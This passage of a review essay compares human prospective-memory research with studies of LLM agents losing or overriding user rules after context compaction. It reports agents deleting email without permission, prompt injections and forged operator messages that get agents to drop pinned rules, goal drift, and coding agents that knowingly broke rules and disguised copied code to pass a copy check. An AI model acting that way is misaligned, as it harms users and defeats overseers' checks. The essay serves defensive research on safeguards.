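*Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type* (Peper, Alakbarova and Ball, 2022) describes a 1998 experiment in which Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein gave people brief reminders roughly a minute before they had to act. Reminding people of both the cue and the action improved performance, but reminding them of only one did not.

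Peper and colleagues found the same pattern with reminders that stayed on the screen. People judged how many syllables words had and also learned word pairs such as "candle" and "elbow". Whenever "candle" came up, they had to type "elbow". A list of the complete pairs at the top of the screen helped them, but a list of only the first words or only the second words did not.

In two of their other experiments, however, a list of cues was enough. Every cue in those experiments called for the same key press, so people had no actions to mix up. It seems a reminder must supply whatever the person is likely to be missing. The blue dot in McDaniel and colleagues' interruption experiment conveyed even less, only that there was a key to press. But those participants had a single simple rule to remember, and the dot was still there when it was time to press the key.

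Peper and colleagues also report that reminders help more when people have more to remember, for example four targets instead of one. But in three earlier experiments, they had compared four targets with eight, or five with ten, and reminders helped about equally with the smaller and larger numbers. They then decided that four targets was already a heavy load and changed the comparison. The explanation is sensible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The benefit probably grows between one target and several, but not much after that.

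Unlike monitoring, reminders did not make people worse at the syllable task. But somebody has to set them up, and people who count on a reminder are more likely to forget if it fails to appear.

### When a reminder has to come

Guynn's reminders had disappeared by the time the cue arrived, which may be part of why half a reminder did not help. Vortac and colleagues had tested timing directly in 1995 with an air traffic control task. Some people had reminders only before the target appeared, others had them throughout, and others had them only for a short period around the target. The reminders worked as long as people could see them when the target was present.

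Leaving a reminder up all the time would satisfy that condition, but people get used to it. In 2011, Loft's group tried aids that appeared only when needed. Participants managed a simulated sector of airspace and had to accept certain aircraft in an unusual way. When one of these aircraft was ready to be accepted, a flashing message appeared with details of the unusual procedure.

The aids reduced errors by 11% when 20 aircraft needed this treatment over 40 minutes. In a second experiment, only one aircraft needed it, about 40 minutes after the instruction, and the aid reduced errors by 34%. The second situation is closer to most fatal lapses, in which someone has to do an unusual thing once, long after deciding to do it.

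The message's position also mattered. A message beside the aircraft helped people accept that aircraft faster, while one elsewhere on the screen did more to reduce interference with their other tasks, such as spotting conflicts. *Recent Reminders with Word-Image Information Can Improve Children's Prospective Memory Performance* offers a reason why placing a reminder near the cue might help: people can treat the reminder as a second, more obvious cue and stop watching for the first.

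An aid like this takes over much of the controller's remembering, because the software has to store which aircraft is unusual and when it will be ready. A controller who changes her mind about an aircraft also has to update the software.

### Reminding an agent

PM-Bench's automatic nudges did not meet these standards because they indicated where to look but not what to do. Reminders that repeat the actual rule have worked better in experiments.

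Mittal tested a reminder format for prompts that combine a formatting rule with other work. The prompt opened with the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", gave the task, and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% in every condition:

| Extra work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
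| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% → 94.8% | 78.5% → 91.5% | 81.9% → 90.0% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% → 92.6% | 72.2% → 100% | 70.4% → 98.1% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% → 98.4% | 78.9% → 100% | 86.8% → 100% |

Mittal mostly credits the last sentence of the prompt, which repeated the demand, but the new format also moved the rule to the top and marked it as important. The task changed too. The original prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as an essay in capitals, and then for the arithmetic. The reminder prompts kept the rule about capitals but dropped the essay, so the answers were about half as long (317 tokens instead of 624 with one problem).

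That matters because many of the original failures came from models that followed the rule in the first part of an answer and dropped it in the second. With only one task in the prompt, a model can't mistake which part the rule covers. This would also explain why compliance with the reminder was usually higher than the 86% to 89% the models reached with no extra work. If the reminder only remedied forgetting, it should return compliance to about that level rather than raise it further.

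Another of Mittal's experiments better isolates the effect of the closing reminder. Prompts had one, two, three or five rules and up to three arithmetic problems, with or without the reminder at the end. An answer passed only if it followed every rule. On average, the reminder raised the pass rate by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. For individual combinations of rules and problems, the change ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each combination had only ten prompts, so a 20-point change amounts to two prompts.

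With one rule, the models already passed at least 85% of the time, so they had little room to improve. They had plenty of room with five rules and three problems, where o4-mini passed only 32.5% of the time, averaged over prompts with and without the reminder. A general instruction to remember everything therefore seems to do little by itself. It resembles the half reminders in Guynn's experiment, because it tells the model that there are rules without repeating them.

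The format may also reduce accuracy. Mittal found that models were less accurate when they had a formatting rule to follow, but the prompts were in this format, so some of the loss could be due to the emphasis on formatting rather than the rule itself.

In their inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues tested a reminder that repeated the rule itself. After compaction, the user's next message told the agent to continue, and in one version it also restated that the agent must not act without permission. Both versions used the same summaries and inbox. Restating the rule reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100.

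Thirteen is still a lot for an agent that received the rule one message earlier. The summaries may have caused this, since at least one of them had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete email, which left the agent with two conflicting accounts of its job. This remedy requires only a sentence from the user, but the user has to know when to write it. People rarely have a reason to repeat an instruction that the agent has been following, and compaction can happen mid-run without the user typing anything.

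One approach is to repeat rules on a schedule. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. Gamage states in the abstract that this restores compliance but did not test it. The three conditions differed only in which tool descriptions the agent received, and none repeated the rules.

The recommended intervals are also too long. They are based on the turn at which half the reports already break the ban on bullet points. The interval for Qwen matches the runs without extra tool descriptions. With those descriptions, Qwen followed the ban in only 10% of reports on turn 5, so a reminder on turn 7 would come too late. If the bullet points return because the model copies its own earlier answers, restating the ban would still leave those answers for it to copy.

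Gamage also suggests ending the session before the rules fail. For Mistral, that would mean stopping at about 15,000 tokens, which would rule out most long tasks.

The best evidence for repeating a rule in a long session comes from Shen and colleagues. In their tests, GPT-5.5 broke safety rules far less often when the request to resume the task repeated those rules. The reminder contained the whole rule and came just before the agent had to act, so it met both conditions from the human research.

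### Putting the intention somewhere else

People usually remind themselves by writing lists, setting alarms and leaving things by the front door. Psychologists call this intention offloading. Researchers traditionally forbade it in laboratory tasks because they wanted to measure memory.

Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, let participants set their own reminders. Participants saw ten numbered circles in a box on their computer screen and had to drag them to the bottom edge in order. One or three of the circles had to go to a different edge, such as the left, when their turn came. Participants could either remember this or move each special circle close to its edge at the start, so that its position would remind them where to drag it when they reached its number.

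In the first experiment, an arithmetic question interrupted half of the 100 participants partway through each round. They set reminders, by moving circles in advance, more often than the others did. They were just as accurate, and both groups put more than 88% of the special circles in the right place. In the next experiment, with 100 new participants, the software locked every circle until its turn so that nobody could set a reminder, and the interrupted group made more mistakes.

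So the interruption did harm only when people had to rely on memory alone. By the standards of the earlier research, a circle beside the left edge is a nearly perfect reminder, because it combines the cue with the action and is in view when the person needs it.

Most people set reminders either nearly every time or never. Those who set more reminders were more accurate, but that correlation is weaker evidence than the locked circles, since careful people may both set more reminders and be more accurate.

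Only about 7 to 14 seconds passed between the start of a round and the first special circle. People can keep repeating something to themselves for that long, so the task may have more to do with keeping an intention in mind than with remembering an errand days later. Interrupted participants also waited about five seconds longer than the others, so the interruption was not the only difference between the groups. Gilbert found that performance predicted whether people carried out a real errand up to a week later, but the link was weak.

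### Rules that compaction can't reach

A scaffold can set reminders of an agent's rules, roughly as Gilbert's participants did with the circles. Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores users' constraints separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for constraints, and the tool adds any it finds to a list. After compaction, the scaffold attaches the list to the end of the summary.

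| Setting | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list | Compliance, summary and original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

In the last column, the researchers attached the rule themselves, so it shows the best result one could expect. The list comes within about two points of it. The list helps far more than telling the summariser to preserve constraints, which still left most of them out in the long chats. Reading only the user's messages probably makes the job much easier, since the model doesn't have to find one sentence among hundreds of pages of tool results.

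The method also takes little compute and requires no training or changes to the main model. For a 100,000-token history, the extra reading took 0.03 seconds when the user had written a single message and at most 12.93 seconds for a chat, where users had written 257 messages on average.

The compliance figures are less impressive than they look, because the model had only two answers to choose from and 54% is close to chance. When one of the models in the same study acted freely with tools, it obeyed only 73% of the time, even with the whole history in its context. Keeping a rule in the text makes it possible for the agent to follow it but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't guarantee that it will.

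The tool also misses rules that don't come from the user. Gamage's agents learned their rules by opening a policy file, which an extractor that reads only user messages would have skipped. Users also change their minds. Wang and colleagues describe how the tool adds constraints to the list, but their tests inserted one rule per history and never withdrew it. A list that kept a ban after the user had lifted it would cause the opposite problem, because the agent would refuse requests that the user now allows.

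*Governance Decay* tests a similar remedy called constraint pinning. The scaffold keeps rules in a separate store, puts them back word for word after each compaction, and checks that they are still there. The seven models broke rules in 30% of sessions after ordinary compaction and in none with pinning. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

An agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the study also tested three models on requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. Agents carried out 99% of these requests when the rule was pinned and 90% when it stayed in its original place, so pinning seems, if anything, to have reduced needless refusals.

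Simpler versions of the same idea can also work. Compaction that always keeps the oldest turn led to no violations, compared with 38% for compaction that keeps only recent turns. A rule in the system message was also safe when the software preserved that message, as Microsoft's Agent Framework does. But the oldest turn contains only the rules stated at the start, and ordinary users generally can't edit the system message.

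Pinning also prevents anyone from removing the rule by tampering with the summary. An attacker who can add text to a web page or document that the agent reads may include an instruction to leave rules out of the next summary. *Governance Decay* tried several wordings of such an instruction on agents without pinning. The most effective wording for each model led to violations in 65% of sessions with Claude, 85% with GLM and 100% with DeepSeek. Pinned agents broke no rules when attacked with one fixed wording. The study didn't test them against the stronger wordings, but these should make little difference because the pinned text never passes through the summariser.

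Attackers can instead target the rule's authority. In one test, a recent message, forged to look like it came from the operator (the company running the agent), said that a new policy replaced the pinned rules. Agents then broke the rules in 17% of sessions. Labelling the pinned rules as ones that no message in the conversation could override reduced this only to 10%. The model receives both the rule and the forgery as text, and cannot reliably identify which one comes from the operator. *Governance Decay* concludes that the operator needs a separate channel that nobody can imitate by adding text.

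Two milder tests caused few violations. A notice in a tool's output that the policy no longer applied led to violations in 2% of sessions, and adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned ones led to none. The second result is reassuring because long lists of rules can cause trouble, as Mittal's prompts with five rules did. However, the models given those prompts had to follow all five rules in one answer, while the pinned agents needed only the relevant one.

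These figures apply only to rules that were saved in the store. The scaffold first has to recognise a rule and copy it there, and Wang and colleagues' tool missed 5% to 10% of rules. *Governance Decay* also excludes rules that nobody states outright, such as a preference a user reveals only by repeatedly correcting the agent.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

The scaffold can also let the agent decide what to write down. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Lose the Thread* gave agents two extra tools for long research questions. One is for keeping notes under the headings of task progress and verified facts. The other clears the history, so the agent starts again with only the system message, the user's question and its notes.

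With these tools and no extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 65.0% of the questions in the GAIA research benchmark, compared with 60.2% without them. On the first 150 questions of BrowseComp, a harder benchmark, the tools raised its score from 22.7% to 30.7%. On one of these questions, the agent without notes settled on the wrong person or thing early and could no longer find the mistake among 42 search results. The agent with notes recovered because it had recorded each fact as it confirmed it.

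Notes can also save money by reducing the number of tokens an agent processes. Qwen3-8B, a small model, used 1,078,000 input tokens per question without the tools and 314,000 with them. Part of the saving came from rereading a shorter history at each step, but more came from taking fewer steps, about 22 per question instead of 45. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent with a written record stops searching again for information it has already found. Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed (19.4% without the tools and 20.4% with them). After training in how to use the tools, it reached 42.8% with only 136,000 tokens, but this training also taught it to answer research questions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the notes alone.

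Weaker models may not be able to handle the extra tools. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.9 points lower with them because it couldn't reliably format requests correctly for four tools instead of two. Clearing the history also discards information the agent might need to correct an earlier mistake. The trained agent cleared its history only about once every five questions.

None of this tests whether notes preserve a user's rules, because the scaffold always kept the user's question word for word and the notes had no heading for constraints. An agent that chooses what to write down could easily do what a summariser does and record only what it needs to finish the job, leaving out the user's rules.

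An agent's own notes may still help it more than a list that someone else supplies. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on purchasing projects, it did better with its own record than with an accurate checklist. In people, the source of a reminder seems to matter less. Peper and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Henry and colleagues, who used the Virtual Week board game and found that reminders helped equally whether the participants or the experimenters had made them.

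### Checks that work when everyone forgets

An alarm sounds in an airliner if the flaps are in the wrong position when the captain pushes the throttles forward for takeoff. This can prevent an accident even if the crew forgot to set the flaps and missed the error on the checklist. The alarm can startle the pilots, who may need a moment to work out what it means, but it doesn't rely on their memory. Several airliners have crashed after the alarm failed.

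The alarm detects that the crew has begun the next step without doing the previous one. It can't detect the forgetting itself, because nothing happens when someone forgets. A scaffold could catch an agent's omissions in the same way, for instance by not accepting a programming task as finished until the agent has run the tests. This could hold up all later steps, although it couldn't make the agent go back and run the tests.

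Prohibitions are easier to enforce because the model only requests actions and the scaffold carries them out. If Yue's scaffold had held every command that deletes email until she pressed a button, her inbox would have been safe even if compaction had removed her instruction. This check would have had to cover every way of deleting email, and an agent that can run commands on a computer may have several.

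The scoring program in *Governance Decay* is a good guide to which rules software can enforce. It checks the agent's final action for violations such as an email to an outside address, a purchase above $100, or a command that deletes part of a live database. A scaffold could run the same check before the action and block any violation, so the agent couldn't break the rule through that tool even if it no longer had the rule.

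However, someone first has to turn the rule into code, and the code needs its own copy of the rule. *Governance Decay* points out that existing policy enforcement methods tend to assume the rule is still present when the agent acts, but compaction can remove it. Many rules are also hard to code. A program can compare a price with a $50 limit, but it can't easily determine whether a reply sounds like a Victorian correspondent or whether the user would miss a particular email.

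When software has to guess, it blocks things it shouldn't, as Zhang and colleagues' gate did in the simulated week of errands.

Asking the user for approval avoids the guess but takes up the user's time. In an inbox like the 460-email one Wang and colleagues built, approving each deletion separately could mean hundreds of decisions, while approving one list would take a few minutes. Frequent requests are also likely to get less attention. A user who has approved 200 harmless requests may well approve the next one without reading it, much as the first officer of Delta 1141 confirmed the flaps. Approval therefore probably works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

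## Whether the human findings carry over to agents

Psychologists have studied lapses like the forgotten flaps for decades, while most of the experiments on agents date from 2026. If the two kinds of failure are similar enough, the older research could help developers spot risky tasks in advance. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People forget deferred intentions because of how the task is arranged, not because they are careless.
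2. Agents lose constraints under the same arrangement: an early instruction, demanding work in between, and no cue at the moment of action.
3. The remedies work by changing that arrangement.

If all three are true, the human findings should predict which agent tasks are at risk and what helps.

### People and the arrangement of their tasks

The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments in which the same people remember or forget depending on what happens while they wait. In McDaniel and colleagues' key-press experiments, each student had both interrupted and uninterrupted waits, and students did worse after the interrupted ones. Carelessness presumably doesn't explain the difference, because a careless student would have been careless after both.

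One objection is that people differ and that effort helps. McDaniel and colleagues limited their second experiment to people with fairly good working memory. In earlier trials, people with poor working memory had tended to press the key as soon as the screen turned red, instead of waiting for the task to change. The controller at Los Angeles had also lost track of aircraft before.

The premise still holds in a modest form. The arrangement of a task strongly affects how often a given person forgets, though some people forget more than others. Even in the selected group, people forgot more often after an interruption, and the blue dot on the screen prevented this increase. The dot doesn't seem to have made people try harder. Those who had it reported no reliable increase in rehearsal, and they compared about as many line drawings during the interruptions as the others did (17 on average in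 both groups).

### The same arrangement in agents

The safety-rule experiment by Shen and colleagues fits the second premise almost exactly. GPT-5.5 rarely broke a rule unless the history was long and the request to resume didn't repeat the rule. Wang and colleagues also found, in a study of long-horizon tasks, that memory failures, including forgotten constraints, made up a larger share of all failures as tasks grew longer. However, they used a model to label the failures, and a record of a broken rule often doesn't show whether the agent had forgotten the rule.

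One objection to applying the human findings to agents is that a model's memory works very differently from a person's. A model processes the rule again at every step and doesn't lose it as hours pass. Compaction can also delete a rule outright, which has no counterpart in one person's memory.

The point about deletion is correct, and the second premise should cover only rules that are still in the text. Research on shift handovers is a better guide to deleted rules. It matters less that agents don't forget as time passes, because in the key-press experiments with people, too, what filled the wait did more harm than the wait itself.

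A model can fail to apply a rule even when the rule is in the text it rereads. On turn 13 of Gamage's experiment, every report by Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number, but 63% of them used the forbidden bullet points. Both rules came from the same policy file, which suggests the model hadn't lost the whole file, although it could have copied the number from its earlier responses.

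Mittal avoids most of this dispute by claiming only that the two kinds of failure are functionally alike. If they are, conditions that make people miss more intentions should make models break more instructions, and whatever helps people should help models. The claim doesn't require a model to have intentions, watch for cues or have a limited supply of attention.

Such a modest claim supports few new predictions, because two systems can respond alike to every condition tested so far for different reasons, and then respond differently to the next one. Expecting an untried remedy to carry over also requires an assumption about the cause. Mittal suggests that demanding work crowds the instruction out of the model's internal processing, but didn't examine that processing.

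The models' behaviour is also less like people's than Mittal suggests. According to Mittal, the models replicate human findings on the effects of load, prominent cues and distance in time. The evidence for the effect of distance in time is that models missed a required ending more often than they broke a ban on commas. This compares two kinds of rule, whereas the human experiments varied the delay before a single action and found that 40 seconds did no more harm than 5.

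Even the effect of load was uneven. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the formatting rule more often with three arithmetic problems (84.4% of the time) than with one or five. The rise may be chance, but it means that one can't predict how many rules a model will break from the number of extra tasks alone.

### Forgetting a rule and overriding it

Another objection to the second premise is that the agent may have taken the rule into account and still broken it, because a user's latest request, a comment in a file or the goal of the task gave it a reason to. Research on forgetting would then not explain the agent's behaviour.

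Psychologists, like people who study agents, need to tell whether a participant who failed to follow an instruction forgot it or knew it but didn't act on it. They begin by asking participants afterwards what they were meant to do. McDaniel and colleagues, for example, had participants write down what they had been told to do after a red screen, and when to do it.

The question can't show whether that person forgot at the time or decided not to bother. Psychologists rule out a deliberate choice mainly through experimental design. Pressing a key takes no effort, nobody gains by skipping it, and McDaniel and colleagues told participants that every part of the session was equally important. Students who had decided to ignore the key would also have ignored it after uninterrupted waits.

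Zhu and Yuan ran the equivalent test for an agent when they asked the model, in a copy of the failed conversation, to list its instructions, and it usually could. Kruthof (2026) ran the same kind of test on a larger scale in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, with seven models and 38 research briefs. Each brief set five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on resources. The model wrote a proposal, and the user then pressed for changes over several turns, such as more novelty or one more component.

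Kruthof used a copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the brief after each of the first five turns. Every final restatement that wasn't cut off by a length limit was at least 80% accurate. Yet the finished proposals stretched or broke a constraint in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6.

The exact rates are unreliable. They ranged from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and of the failures Claude found, it classified 91% as stretching a constraint rather than clearly violating it. But human raters who didn't know the model or condition confirmed the trend, finding a clear violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

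Kruthof concludes that forgetting can't explain the failures, because the models could still restate the constraints. A psychologist could draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since people whose prospective memory fails usually still know the instruction but don't act on it. Part of this disagreement is over what "forgetting" means. Restating the constraints is also weaker evidence for a model than for a person because, as Kruthof points out, the brief was still in the text, so a model could restate a rule that had no influence on its proposal.

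So the agent test needs additional evidence, as the human one does. If an agent has lost track of a rule, repeating the rule just before it acts should prevent most violations. If it is overriding the rule, violations should often continue after a reminder and become more common as the reasons for breaking the rule get stronger. The agent may also mention the rule in its plans before breaking it. A plan that omits the rule is only weak evidence that the agent lost track of it, because models' written plans don't always include everything that influenced their actions.

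Kruthof also tested reminders, in a version where the models had to review the brief after the second and fourth turns. The failure rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but barely changed for Llama (from 93% to 92%). The remaining failures look more like overriding the brief than forgetting it. However, two more turns followed the second reminder, so it may have come too early by the standards of the human research. A request for another component can also conflict directly with a limit in the brief, and a model that grants it may be prioritizing the user's latest request. The key-press experiments involved no comparable conflict.

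### Agents under competing pressure

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system message set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but the agents also received news stories and investor emails that favoured profit instead. The main drift score was the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the goal, compared with a run without this pressure. An agent that spent 80% of its budget on these stocks without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

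All four models drifted. When the assigned goal was profit and the messages argued for lower emissions, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The scores fell sharply when the system message added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal". The models are now old, but the follow-up experiments are still useful because they looked for the cause of the drift.

In a second setup, the agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. This is close to an event-based intention, and the agents had to use a tool to find out whether the event had happened. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The agents were worse at selling the polluting stocks left over from the first phase than at choosing new ones.

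Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, which suggests that distance from the instruction wasn't the main problem. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own past responses with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these responses, as expected if agents tend to repeat what they have been doing. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that the bullet points in Gamage's experiment came back through imitation.

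When asked at the end of a run which goal it was following, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, but GPT-4o mini usually did under combined pressure and goal switching, in a large majority of runs. Psychologists instead ask people what they were told to do. An agent might report that it is pursuing profit and still be able to quote the instruction to cut emissions. Asking both questions would help distinguish an agent that has adopted another goal from one that has lost track of its original goal.

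In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

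In the goal-switching version, agents that took over often spent new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they already held. This looks like a prospective memory failure, since they knew the goal but left out a step. Some of it may be misunderstanding, though, because GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently after takeover only when the system message stated that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. Most of the models also recovered much better in a second simulation, where they had to prioritize hospital patients.

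*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the two explanations. The agents handled 12 programming requests under a rule in the system message, with ten runs for each model and condition. In some runs, the code comments contained arguments against the rule. One check counted every violation. In a second check, another model counted only the violations that the agent had openly planned.

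One rule required the agent to skip a repeated security check to save time, while the comments were in favor of security. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in every run, and according to the second check, all of these violations were planned. The agent was overriding the rule, but the number of violations rose over the session as it would with forgetting. A rising failure rate is therefore not enough to distinguish overriding from forgetting.

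Another rule told the agent to write passwords into the code to make testing easier. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the session went on, even without comments against it, but the second check did not find matching plans. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been unable to follow the rule properly. The violations could also be lapses, or the agents may have overridden the rule without saying so.

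The experiment shows that agents can break a rule knowingly, but the planned violations weren't necessarily disobedient. Some comments read like new company orders, with phrases like "effective immediately", so an agent could reasonably have thought the original rule was out of date. The agents also mostly broke rules that made the software less secure or less private, which many human programmers would hesitate to follow too.

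### When agents began to break the rules

The timing of violations is another clue. In their main text, Salle and colleagues write that rule-breaking began before the first compaction in their experiments, so lost rules can't explain when agents start to cheat. Their appendix supports this for only one of the three models it covers. The table shows when each run's first violation happened:

| First violation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
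|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 10 runs | 1 run | 0 runs |
| After compaction, with the rule in the latest summary | 0 runs | 0 runs | 3 runs |
| After compaction, with the rule missing from it | 1 run | 9 runs | 6 runs |
| Unclear | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

In runs of about 1,400 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 typically broke a rule within the first 30 or so. By then, compaction had deleted nothing and the agent had done little work since the instruction, so the arrangement in the second premise was hardly present. Breaking the rules against copying or downloading the original program also made the job much easier. It therefore seems more likely that the agent overrode the rules than that it forgot them. In some of the study's runs, agents disguised a copy of the original program to get it past a check for copies, which is hard to explain as forgetting.

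The two GPT models mostly broke rules that a summary had already omitted. But GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted about nine rules in ten, so most of its violations would have followed an omission even if omissions had no effect. Violations could also cause omissions. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already doing something forbidden may have little incentive to repeat the ban in its summary.

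In their records of real coding sessions, some user constraints became relevant again after compaction. Of these, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had omitted (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance. The controlled experiments in *Governance Decay* are better evidence that a missing rule leads to violations, because putting the rule back into the same summary stopped the violations.

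These studies support the second premise for only some failures. An agent may break a rule because compaction deleted it, because nothing prompted the agent to apply it at the right moment, or because the agent gave something else more weight. The human research is mainly relevant to the second cause.

### Why the remedies work

The third premise is well supported for people. The blue dot changed only what they could see when it was time to act. It gave no new information about the task and came with no reward.

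A successful reminder doesn't prove that an agent's original failure was a lapse, because a remedy may work without helping the agent remember. Repeating a rule places it closer to the action, but it also gives the order again, which might restrain an agent that was about to override the rule. The firmer wording in Arike and colleagues' system message reduced drift without moving the goal any closer to the decision. When a scaffold blocks a forbidden action, the agent doesn't have to remember anything.

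The argument can still hold, because it requires only that a better arrangement reduces failures. Shen and colleagues reduced them by repeating the rule at the end of an equally long history. But the right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. A reminder at the right moment should help with lapses. If compaction has deleted the rule, the agent needs a stored copy. If the agent has a strong reason to break the rule, a reminder may help as little as Kruthof's did with Llama, and blocking the action is safer.

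This leaves the narrower conclusion that the human findings should help predict failures when the rule is still in the agent's context and the agent has little reason to break it.

### Six predictions

The table below compares six predictions from the human research with the experiments on agents. "Supported" means that agents behaved as predicted in at least one experiment, not that the cause was the same. Several of the predictions are also unsurprising, since few people would expect extra work to improve compliance. The first is more surprising, but it applies only to short waits, because students in an air traffic simulator got worse when they had to wait longer. Another human finding did not carry over to coding agents, which were disrupted less when an interruption resembled the main task, whereas several studies of people found the reverse.

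The last prediction is the least certain even for people. McDaniel and colleagues recommend using reminders sparingly so that they stand out, and their blue dot was on the screen for only 4 of the 32 minutes. They say a constant reminder didn't help in Vortac and colleagues' air traffic experiment, but other accounts of that experiment contradict this.

| Condition | Prediction from human research | Result in agents | Reason |
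|---|---|---|---|
| Delay alone | A short wait does little harm | Supported | Filler text mostly caused little drift in Arike and colleagues' agents |
| Interruption | A second task makes people less likely to return to the first | Supported | Voice agents resumed their reports less often after a question than after a pause |
| Cue at the moment of action | A reminder that is present when it is time to act prevents lapses | Supported | GPT-5.5 broke far fewer safety rules when the request to resume repeated them |
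| Competing load | Demanding work causes more lapses | Supported | Extra work lowered compliance in all three of Mittal's models, though unevenly |
| Pull of habit | People slip back into what they usually do | Supported | Models broke coding rules more often when the rules went against their defaults |
| Frequent reminders | Reminders that are always present lose their effect | Untested | Gamage proposed repeating rules on a schedule but didn't try it, and PM-Bench's regular nudges didn't repeat a rule |
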